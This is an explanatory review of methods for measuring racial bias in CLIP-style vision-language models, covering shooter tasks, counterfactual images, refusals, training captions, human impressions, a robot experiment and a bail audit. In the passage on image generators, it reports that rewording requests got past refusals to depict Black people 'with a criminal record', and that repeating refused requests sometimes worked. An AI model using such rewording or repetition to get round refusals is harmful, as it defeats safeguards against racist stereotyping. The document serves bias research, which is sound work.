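Blur can produce the same error rate as a deadline, but in the drift diffusion model a deadline narrows the boundaries, whereas blur mainly lowers the drift rate. In the earlier example, a hurried person with boundaries of 1.0 and a drift rate of 3 made errors 4.7% of the time. A person looking at a blurred object, with boundaries of 1.36 and a drift rate of 2.2, would have about the same error rate but take about 280 milliseconds to decide instead of about 150. CLIP has no response times, so researchers cannot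 use them to tell the two situations apart or to detect a bias that may appear in people only as a delay, such as the slower recognition of tools in the brain-scanning study from Columbia University.

Blur also removes information about the object faster than information about the man. The most widely used CLIP models shrink every picture to 224 by 224 pixels, so a handgun that takes up 5% of the picture's width is about 11 pixels wide. If a tester first reduces the picture to 56 pixels across, the gun is less than three pixels wide, but the man's skin colour is still easy to see. Any racial difference in gun scores would then come almost entirely from the man's appearance.

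Blur is a poor imitation of time pressure but a useful test in its own right. Security cameras often record small, unclear objects, so it matters how much the person in the image affects a classifier's output when the object is hard to identify. A tester should blur only the object in one condition and the whole picture in another, at several strengths. For models that write out their reasoning before answering, limiting the length of that reasoning might be closer to a deadline.

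### Whether the embedding records the object

CLIP computes a picture's embedding before comparing it with any label, so labels that name the object cannot direct the image encoder to the man's hand. Menon, Chandratreya and Vondrick (2022), in *Task Bias in Vision-Language Models*, tested what the embedding favours when a picture has several correct descriptions. They compared two descriptions at a time, such as one of an object and one of an action, and recorded which was closer to the picture's embedding. Overall, the object was closer 48.7% of the time and the action 51.3%. For most individual pictures, however, CLIP strongly favoured one of the two, and it was hard to predict which. It sometimes favoured a minor object over an obvious action, or a few small letters over everything else.

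Rewording the labels did not reliably help. When Menon and colleagues added a phrase specifying an object rather than an action, the model chose the object 37.5% less often. Training a small addition to the image input produced the intended kind of answer in at least 99% of cases, without changing the model.

The problem should be smaller in a shooter task, because "gun", "phone" and "wallet" are all objects. But if the embedding mostly represents a street corner or a shop sign, it may contain too little information about the object to separate the labels, and the man's appearance could decide the result. So scenes should contain no readable text. A tester could also use a trained addition like the one Menon and colleagues describe, as long as the training pictures didn't link race with guns.

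Models that answer in words can also overlook what is plainly visible. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) reports a test that asked five models whether an animal had four legs. They were always right about ordinary pictures, but averaged only 25% accuracy on altered ones, such as a puma with five legs. In a related test with several kinds of altered pictures, removing the background raised accuracy by 21 percentage points. The models evidently relied on what such subjects normally look like. A model that associates a setting with guns might likewise overlook a phone, so every scene must appear equally often with Black and White men.

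### Making pictures that differ only in race

Photographs of different men always differ in more than race, so several groups have used artificial or edited pictures. CausalFace, the collection of artificial faces that Hausladen and colleagues used, would be a good source of faces, but a shooter task also needs bodies, hands and objects.

Editing real photographs solves part of this. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) changes only the face in each photograph. It then shows models two versions and asks them to choose, for instance, which person seems better educated or which they would feel more comfortable asking for directions. As a check, the study mirrored the pictures and repeated two of the questions. The answers agreed for 91% of pictures on education and 82% on salary, so nearly a fifth of the salary answers differed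 even though nothing relevant had changed. A shooter task should include the same check, because a race effect is meaningful only if changing race alters more answers than mirroring does.

A shooter task needs to change the man's hand as well as his face, since a Black man's face above a White man's hand would look odd and the hand is right next to the object. But a black pistol stands out more against light skin than against dark skin, so changing the hand also changes how visible the gun is. Using silver guns and pale phones as well as black ones would partly balance this. A tester could also put gloves on all the men in some of the pictures, which would make the area around the object identical.

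Image generators can add much more than the user requests. In *Physiognomy Revisited*, Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026) asked commercial image models from OpenAI and Google to edit artificial faces to make each person look Hispanic, Asian, Black or White, and to show them either "with a criminal record" or "without a criminal record". They then trained a separate classifier to tell which of the two phrases had been used for each picture. It was right about 97% of the time for pictures from OpenAI's model.

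Datta and colleagues found that the "criminal" pictures often had mugshot backgrounds, police placards and added text, which would make the task trivial, so they changed the request to forbid these. Accuracy fell from 97% to 86% for OpenAI's model and from 83% to 77% for Google's, still well above the 50% expected by chance. For Qwen, a model whose weights are public, it was only 54% to 61%, depending on the request. Something else therefore still distinguished the commercial models' pictures, perhaps facial features, expressions, clothing or lighting, but it can't be identified from the accuracy figures. In a parallel experiment on sexual orientation, they tested cropped faces and neutral expressions, and much of the difference remained.

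Images generated from the prompts "a Black man with a gun" and "a Black man with a phone" could have the same problem. The generator might give the armed man a scowl and place him in a dark alley, and a classifier could then identify the gun correctly from the expression and setting alone. It would be safer to start from one picture and replace only the object.

Refusals can also distort a set of generated pictures. With the original request, OpenAI's model refused 79.3% of the edits to make someone look like a Black person with a criminal record, but only 17.3% of those for a Black person without one. From 100 starting faces, that leaves about 21 pictures of the first kind and 83 of the second, and so at most 21 matched pairs. These would not be a random sample, since refusals also depended on the starting pictures. When the requests were reworded, both companies' models complied with more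 than 97% of them. OpenAI's model sometimes refused a request and then accepted it later, so a tester might fill some of the gaps by repeating requests. But the pictures obtained that way could still differ from the ones the model would never make.

### When the model declines to answer

Most current models answer in words and can refuse to answer, unlike CLIP, which always picks one of the labels it is given. Anyone who gives these models a shooter task has to decide how to handle refusals, which are missing data, much like trials on which a person misses the deadline. If refusals depend on race, leaving them out can create a racial difference in the results or hide one.

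Suppose a model looks at 100 unarmed Black men and 100 unarmed White men. These numbers are invented:

| Target | "Gun" | Harmless object | Refused | False alarms among answers | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 10 | 60 | 30 | 14% | 10–40% |
| White men | 10 | 85 | 5 | 11% | 10–15% |

The false alarm rate is 10% for both groups when refusals are included in the total, but higher for Black men when they are excluded. The last column gives the rates if every refusal is counted as "harmless object" or every refusal as "gun". These ranges overlap, so either group could have the higher rate. The model refuses far more often for Black men, and a tester should report that as a separate result.

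In PAIRS, Fraser and Kiritchenko scored an innocent reading as 1, a criminal reading as −1 and a refusal as 0. Treating a refusal as halfway between the two readings can hide differences in how often models call people criminals. A model with 60% innocent readings, 20% criminal readings and 20% refusals would score 0.4. So would a model with 50% innocent readings, 10% criminal readings and 40% refusals, although it called people criminals half as often. Refusal rates on the crime questions were similar for the two races, ranging across models from 7% to 22% for White people and from 10% to 18% for Black people, so the scoring probably didn't hide much.

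Forcing a model to answer avoids missing data but may change what the test measures. Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, gave four models pictures of workers whose gender was not visible. Three of the models almost never mentioned a gender when asked what the person was doing. When required to guess, all four called most of the hairdressers men (88% to 97%), although 92% of US hairdressers are women. The forced answers revealed a default that the free descriptions did not, but don't show how often the models would call a hairdresser "he" in ordinary use.

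A clear picture of a gun or a phone leaves less room for such defaults, because the correct answer is visible. If the picture is blurred, a forced choice would again measure mostly defaults. It is probably best to run the task both with and without an "I can't tell" option. Marin-Llobet and colleagues also asked for a guess without showing any picture, which is an easy way to find out how much of the answer comes from the wording of the question.

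### What false gun alarms can tell us

Two real incidents resemble errors in a shooter task. The first involved Google's image-labelling service. Kayser-Bril (2020), in *AlgorithmWatch identifies racial bias in Google Vision Cloud algorithm; Google apologises*, reported that the service labelled a picture of a dark-skinned person holding a thermometer "gun" and a similar picture with a light-skinned person "electronic device". Two other articles differ on the details. Kayser-Bril's *Unchecked use of computer vision by police carries high risks of discrimination*, from the same month, gives the second label as "tool", and AlgorithmWatch's *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes* describes the pictures as two versions of the same hand. Google apologised and changed the system, but said its investigation had found objects mislabelled as firearms "across a range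 of skin tones".

The second incident took place in October 2025 at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. The Baltimore Banner reported that Omnilert, an AI system that looks for guns in camera footage, flagged a student who had been eating from a bag of Doritos. Police pointed their weapons at him. According to *A Doritos Bag, a Police Response, and an AI Accountability Crisis* (Stewart, 2025), he was 16, and officers searched and handcuffed him before they realised he was unarmed. The Kansas City Defender identifies him as Black.

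The police response resulted from human decisions as well as the software's mistake. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *Staff and Community Update* (2025), the system issued its alert at 7:04 p.m., and safety staff reviewed and cancelled it within two minutes. At 7:17 the principal nevertheless reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. The first officer arrived at 7:23, in response to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. If race influenced what happened, it could have affected the software's output, the principal's decision or how the officers behaved.

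We can't tell from the incident whether the software is biased, because we don't know whether it would have flagged a White student with the same bag, or how many Black and White students walked past the cameras with snacks and phones without setting off an alarm. Even if the bias were strong, one false alarm would be weak evidence of it. Suppose equal numbers of unarmed Black and White people pass a system's cameras, and its false alarm rates are 20% for Black people and 12% for White people, as in the worked example. Then 62.5% of its false alarms would involve Black people, compared with 50% for an unbiased system. A given false alarm is therefore only 1.25 times as likely to involve a Black person if the system is biased as if it isn't.

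The thermometer pictures are better evidence because they include a comparison. But they show only one object, and a label can switch between two nearly identical pictures when the scores are close. Neither case measures hits, and a system that reported a gun in every picture would also have made both errors.

Companies that sell gun detectors have much more data. ZeroEyes (2021) described a study of 29,817 false-alarm images from its detector, collected at 11 sites. The images contained 278,695 people, and the detector mistook 183 of them for guns. ZeroEyes concluded that skin tone made no significant difference, but its account gives no rates by skin tone. Even if the 183 had been split evenly between two equally common groups, the true rate could still be about a third higher in one group than in the other.

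ZeroEyes also counted people whom the detector mistook for guns, whereas the shooter task tests whether the detector mistakes a phone for a gun more often when a Black person holds it. The company could measure this by having Black and White volunteers walk past its cameras with the same phones, wallets and replica guns.

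## How the scores relate to training captions, human judgements and system behaviour

A face doesn't show whether someone is a criminal, so researchers have to compare a "criminal" score with other evidence, such as the captions a model learned from, people's impressions of the same faces, and the behaviour of systems that use the model. These comparisons are informative only if the score could have failed to match the other evidence. When researchers calculate the score and the outcome from the same similarities, the two will tend to match regardless of what the score means.

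### Crime words in the training captions

If CLIP-style models learn to link race with crime from their training data, the link should be visible in the captions. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* examines the smaller of the two datasets used to train the models in the Chicago portrait tests. The team recovered about 376 million of its captioned pictures and found almost 200 million people who appeared large enough to analyse. A classifier then labelled each person's apparent race, marking more than half as "unclear".

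Two people labelled 648 of the pictures to check the classifier. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement, the classifier agreed with them at 0.64, and they agreed with each other at 0.65. The classifier's labels are therefore about as good as a person's, but people often disagree about who looks White, Latino or Middle Eastern.

The team picked out the captions that contained any of 63 crime words, and compared the racial mix of the people in those pictures with the mix in the whole collection:

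| Group | Share among crime captions, relative to its usual share |
|---|---|
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

A picture of a Black person was about 1.9 times as likely as a picture of a White person to have a crime word in its caption (1.51 divided by 0.78). For Middle Eastern people, the ratio is about 3.9.

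The collection contains about four times as many White people as Black people, so in absolute numbers it still has roughly twice as many crime captions with White people. CLIP's associations probably reflect the rates more than the counts, because training also makes mismatched images and captions less similar, and a crime caption is often mismatched with White faces simply because they are common.

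The 63 words include "criminal", "thief" and "thug", but also "arrest", "acquittal", "prosecution" and "malware". The person in a picture captioned "arrest" may be a police officer or a victim. Since the figures combine all the words, we can't tell from them how often "criminal" itself appears with each group.

The Middle Eastern figure is the hardest to interpret. Of the non-neutral captions for Middle Eastern people, 40% were negative, the highest share of any group, so the link may not be specific to crime. The images also show clothing. If the classifier is more likely to label a man Middle Eastern when he is wearing military clothing, that will exaggerate the link with words such as "terrorist".

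The team also had a model write new descriptions of the people, and these rarely contained crime words. This suggests that much of the link comes from what caption writers added rather than from what the pictures show, although the model's developers may have trained it to avoid such words.

### From captions to scores

For gender, the team could directly test whether a model had learned the pattern found in the captions. For each of over 2,000 words for social categories, such as "sailor", they calculated how often captions containing the word went with pictures of women rather than men. They then measured how much closer CLIP placed the same word to pictures of women than to pictures of men. The correlation between the two measures was 0.84 when the test pictures came from LAION-400M, and 0.75 and 0.80 with two other sets of pictures. Simple co-occurrence therefore accounts for roughly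 60% to 70% of the variation in the model's gender bias.

This result is informative because one number comes from counting captions and the other from a trained model, so the arithmetic doesn't force them to agree. However, the fit was weaker for the words in So-B-IT, the list from which the team took many of its crime words.

The same analysis for race was inconclusive, because too few pictures pair each word with people who are not White. If a group makes up 2% of the pictures, a word that appears in 200 captions would appear with that group about four times. One news photograph copied across several websites could double that count.

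The captions and the "criminal" scores mostly rank racial groups in the same order, but it would be wrong to say that captions explain 60% to 70% of the racial gap in the scores. Among the groups in the Chicago portraits, Black people have the strongest link with crime words in the captions, followed by Latino people, with White and East Asian people tied. The models trained on LAION-400M applied the label "criminal" in the same order in five of six comparisons (three model designs, with men and women separately). The exception was ViT-L-14, which labelled more White men than Latino men "criminal".

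A random order would match about one time in 12, so five matches out of six is encouraging. But the six comparisons share their captions, labels and photographer, and they don't establish how large the gap should be. To show that the captions cause the gap, researchers would need to change how often crime words appear with each group and then train new models.

The captions also help interpret OpenAI's FairFace test, in which White faces received crime labels more often than Black faces. LAION-400M is an attempt to replicate OpenAI's private training data. If the captions in both collections link race and crime in similar ways, they cannot explain the higher rate for White faces, and competition from the race names is a more likely explanation.

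Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026), in *Unmasking LAION-5B*, audited the larger family of datasets that includes LAION-2B. They sampled about a million web addresses, retrieved 464,161 images and found 79,902 usable faces. Two classifiers each labelled 50% to 60% of these faces as White. This is consistent with the annotation of LAION-400M, in which White people were about 28% of everyone detected but more than half of those to whom the classifier assigned a race.

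The audit did not examine crime words, and a group's small share of the pictures does not show a link with crime. The audit does test one indirect explanation, though. If Black people in the collection looked angry more often, a model might link them with crime because of their expressions. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues found only subtle links between race and expression, and these partly depended on which classifier they used. The link between gender and expression was clearer, with men overrepresented among angry faces. Expression might help explain why men receive crime labels more often than women, but the audit gives little reason to think it explains the racial gap. The evidence against that explanation is not strong either, because the classifiers make many mistakes. One was right about race only 68% of the time on a standard test, and the expression classifier was right 66% of the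 time, so the audit could have missed real links.

### Agreement with human raters

People quickly form impressions of strangers from their faces and often agree on them, even when the impressions are wrong. *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* (Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues, 2024) tested whether 43 CLIP models reproduce these impressions. The test used 1,004 computer-generated faces, each rated by at least 30 people on 34 attributes, including age and trustworthiness.

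For each face, they subtracted its similarity to one caption from its similarity to the opposite one, such as "a photo of someone who is devious" from "a photo of someone who is trustworthy". They then calculated the rank correlation between these differences and the average human ratings. The table shows some of the results for 27 of the models, nine for each size of training collection:

| Attribute | 80 million pairs | 400 million pairs | 2 billion pairs |
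|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Gay | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Smart | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Trustworthy | −0.06 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| Black | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| White | −0.03 | 0.12 | 0.00 |

The models matched people best on the attributes that people agreed about most. Across the 34 attributes, agreement among the raters correlated with how well the models matched the raters' judgements, at 0.72 to 0.76 depending on the model family. Wolfe and colleagues conclude that a model is more likely to learn a bias that is widely shared in a society.

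That is plausible, but there are two other explanations. People agree most about things they can see, such as a smile, and these are easier for a model to recognise. Disagreement among raters also makes their average less reliable, which limits how strongly any score can correlate with it. With a reliability of 0.25, for example, even a perfect score could not correlate with the average above 0.5. A better test would compare attributes that are equally invisible in a face but differ in how much people agree about them.

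The size of the training collection affected the correlations much less than agreement among raters did. In the regression, going from 80 million to 2 billion pairs raises the expected correlation by only about 0.08. The results only partly support Wolfe and colleagues' claim that human-like impressions of invisible attributes, such as trustworthiness and sexuality, emerge only with the largest collection. Trustworthiness roughly fits, but the correlation for "gay" was already 0.41 with 400 million pairs. The correlation for "smart", which is just as invisible in a face, did not rise between 400 million and 2 billion.

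The results for race are surprisingly poor, since people readily agree about who looks Black or White. The caption for "white" may be part of the reason, because it was contrasted with "a photo of someone". CLIP tends to treat White people as the default, so a White face may be about as close to "someone" as to "someone who is white", and the difference between the two similarities would then be close to zero. A low correlation can therefore result from poorly chosen captions, even if the model's embeddings distinguish the faces.

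None of the 34 attributes was criminality. If people rated how criminal each face looked and a model's "criminal" scores matched their ratings, this would be good evidence that the model reproduces a shared stereotype. It would not show that criminals' faces look different, because the raters cannot know who is a criminal. Most of the raters in this study were White Americans, so the stereotype would be theirs rather than everyone's.

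Such a match would not even show that the model has the same racial bias as the raters. These numbers are invented:

| Face | People's rating of "criminal" | Model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Black 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Black 2 | 2 | 1 |
| White 1 | 3 | 4 |
| White 2 | 1 | 2 |

The rank correlation is 0.6, higher than for most of the attributes in the study. But people rate the Black faces as more criminal on average (3 against 2), while the model scores the White faces higher (3 against 2). The correlation is high because people and the model both rate the first face of each race as more criminal than the second, perhaps because the second person is smiling. Something similar may affect the results for trustworthiness. Faces that people rated as trustworthy tended to be cute, whereas those that a CLIP model rated as trustworthy tended to be happy and smart. To validate a racial gap in a model's scores,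 researchers should therefore compare it with the gap in people's ratings, using faces that all have the same expression.

Wolfe and colleagues also examined an image generator that uses CLIP to interpret prompts. A measure based on the human ratings scored its images of White people as more attractive, dominant and electable than its images of Black people. There was no significant difference in trustworthiness, the attribute closest to the opposite of criminality. However, the measure barely distinguished images generated as "trustworthy" from those generated as "devious", so it would probably have missed any difference.

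### Retrieval from the same similarities

Ghate and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.83 between bias in embeddings and bias in search results. This may be limited evidence that embedding scores predict behaviour, at least in one experiment where both measures came from cosine similarities between the same portrait and words from a single list of about 20,000. Each portrait's bias score was how much closer it was to 25 very pleasant words than to 25 very unpleasant ones. To measure bias in the search results, the researchers had the model retrieve the 500 words on the list closest to the portrait, then averaged the pleasantness ratings that people had given those words.

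One calculation uses 50 extreme words and the other searches the whole list. The high correlation between them shows that a result based on 50 words holds for many others, so it does not depend on a few arbitrary words. This is evidence that the score is consistent, but it does not show that the score predicts how a system treats people.

The correlation also does not show whether differences between races carry over into the search results, because Ghate and colleagues calculated it separately for each group, for example among 1,000 pictures of Black women. If the search made the results for every Black woman more unpleasant by the same amount, the gap between the groups would grow but the correlation would stay the same.

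The correlations differ between groups. In one model, they fell to 0.51 for Asian men and 0.53 for Black men in text-to-picture searches. But a correlation also falls when the items in a group are very similar, so the differences are not necessarily evidence of bias.

The embedding scores linked Black women and Black men more strongly with unpleasant words and pictures than they did the other four groups. The "criminal" results on the Chicago portraits may therefore reflect a general association between Black faces and unpleasant words, rather than one specific to crime. However, the scores average tests that used portraits with tests that used phrases such as "Black woman", so the phrases might be responsible for the link.

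*Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* provides some evidence for that from 131 CLIP models. When the tests compared faces with words, as a zero-shot classifier does, the average race effect was reversed, with Black faces closer to the pleasant words than White faces were. That study used different faces, so the two results do not directly contradict each other. Researchers could find out whether the crime labels reflect general unpleasantness by running both kinds of test on the Chicago portraits with the same models.

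### Training data and task performance

The study of 131 models was mainly about where bias comes from. The researchers ran 26 association tests on each model, all about pleasantness, and compared the scores with how developers had built and trained it. Only the choice of training dataset made a statistically significant difference, while the number of parameters, the model's design and the size of the dataset did not.

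Bias was highest in models whose developers had used a neural network to select good training pictures. Their effect sizes were about 0.6 higher than those of models trained on CC12M, a collection whose makers had replaced people's names in the captions with a general word for a person. The regression probably makes these results look more certain than they are, because it treats a model's 26 scores as independent observations.

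This comparison is a fair test of the scores because a model's training collection is known independently of its embeddings. Like the caption counts for gender, it supports the idea that bias scores reflect the training data. But it does not show which captions are responsible, and none of the 26 tests used crime words.

The researchers also compared the scores with accuracy on 35 zero-shot tasks, which ranged from recognising everyday objects to finding signs of diabetes in pictures of the eye. These tasks use different pictures and labels from the association tests. More accurate models had stronger links between flowers and pleasantness (correlations of 0.44 to 0.69) and between musical instruments and pleasantness (0.71 to 0.82). For race, accuracy correlated significantly with the scores only when both the people and the attributes were pictures (0.35), not when faces were compared with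 words.

Even a strong correlation would show only that models that recognise objects more accurately have stronger associations. It would not validate a crime score, because accuracy at recognising objects does not measure how a system treats Black and White people.

### A robot told to pick the criminal

Hundt, Agnew and colleagues (2022) tested behaviour more directly in *Robots Enact Malignant Stereotypes*. They gave a CLIP-based robot commands such as "pack the criminal block in the brown box". The blocks had photographs of faces on them, and the people pictured varied in race and gender.

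Persfin's *These robots were trained on AI. They became racist and sexist* reports that the experiment used simulated robots and 62 commands, and that the robots chose Black men as "criminals" 9% more often than White men. The Swaddle's *New Experiment Shows Robots With Faulty AI Make Sexist, Racist Decisions* reports a different comparison, in which the robot was 10% more likely to choose Black men when the command was "criminal block" than when it was "person block".

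The comparison with "person block" is more useful for measuring a link with crime, because a robot might choose Black men's blocks more often whatever the command. The size of the effect is less clear, because "9% more often" could mean either nine percentage points, which would be a substantial gap, or a 9% relative increase. A relative increase of 9% on a low rate, such as from 10% to 10.9%, would be a gap of less than one point.

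None of the photographs showed a criminal, so the correct response was to leave the blocks alone. Hundt and colleagues regard putting any of the blocks in the box as physiognomy. But the robot had no way to decline, so it could select a block that fitted the command badly, as in any forced choice.

A racial gap also measures only part of the harm. A robot that packed Black and White men equally often would have no gap, but it would still be wrong every time it moved a block. Researchers who repeat the experiment should give the robot the option of doing nothing and report separately how often it acts and whom it chooses.

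The robot's choices are partly independent of an embedding score. CLIP still has to match the command with the pictures on the blocks, so a link between Black faces and "criminal" in its embeddings could affect the choice directly. But the robot also needs training to find and move objects, and Ramos and colleagues found that further training of this sort can break the connection between a CLIP model's bias and the bias of the system built on it. The robot might therefore have been unbiased even if its CLIP model was biased.

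The experiment shows that racial bias can affect a robot's actions, but because it tested only one method, it cannot show whether the "criminal" score would have predicted that bias. To test this, researchers would need to compare several robots that differ only in their CLIP models and check whether models with larger gaps in the embeddings also produce larger gaps in behaviour.

### Bail decisions from prison photographs

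*Judging by Appearances?* (Basu, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) examines the outcome furthest removed from an embedding score, a written decision about a legal case. The researchers gave four models photographs of Illinois prisoners together with the facts of Indian criminal cases, translated from Hindi, and asked whether the accused should get bail. They paired each case with photographs of Black men, Black women, White men and White women, and compared the models' answers with the Indian courts' decisions.

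The models did badly, with accuracy between 42% and 58%, and their stated confidence was high in about 68% of the cases in which they wrongly denied bail. Basu and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between the groups on their fairness measures.

This might seem to show that race did not affect the decisions, but the fairness measures could not have detected the most obvious kind of bias. The first is a ratio:

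ratio = share of people who should get bail but are denied it / share of people who should be denied bail and are

A ratio of 1 means that the model denies bail equally often whether or not the person should get it. In the original models, the ratio ranged from 0.70 to 0.97, and the four groups' ratios differed by at most 0.05 within each model.

Suppose a model ignores the facts of the case and denies bail to 90% of Black men and 60% of White men. The ratio is 0.9 / 0.9 for Black men and 0.6 / 0.6 for White men. Both equal 1, so the model looks fair even though it denies bail to Black men 1.5 times as often.

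The second fairness measure is the share of denials that are correct. It adds nothing here, because every group has the same cases. If π is the share of cases in which the court denied bail, then:

share of denials that are correct = π / (π + (1 − π) × ratio)

The published figures imply that π is about 0.37, so in the example 37% of the denials would be correct for both Black and White men. Basu and colleagues conclude from their two measures that the models deny bail to men slightly more often than to women, but this does not follow either, for the same reason. Finding out whether the models treat the groups differently requires comparing the denial rates, which neither measure contains.

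The prison photographs may also have hidden a difference, if their format made the models suspicious of everyone.

The audit also did not measure how closely any photograph matched the word "criminal", so it cannot show whether that score predicts decisions, but its design would suit such a test well. One of the four models, LLaVA-NeXT, uses an image encoder based on CLIP. A researcher could use that CLIP model to calculate a "criminal" score for each photograph, then check whether photographs with higher scores lead to more denials when the facts of the case are the same. LLaVA-NeXT's answer also depends on the written facts and on a separate language model, so the scores might not correlate with denials. If they did, that would be much better evidence that the score predicts behaviour than a correlation with search results is.
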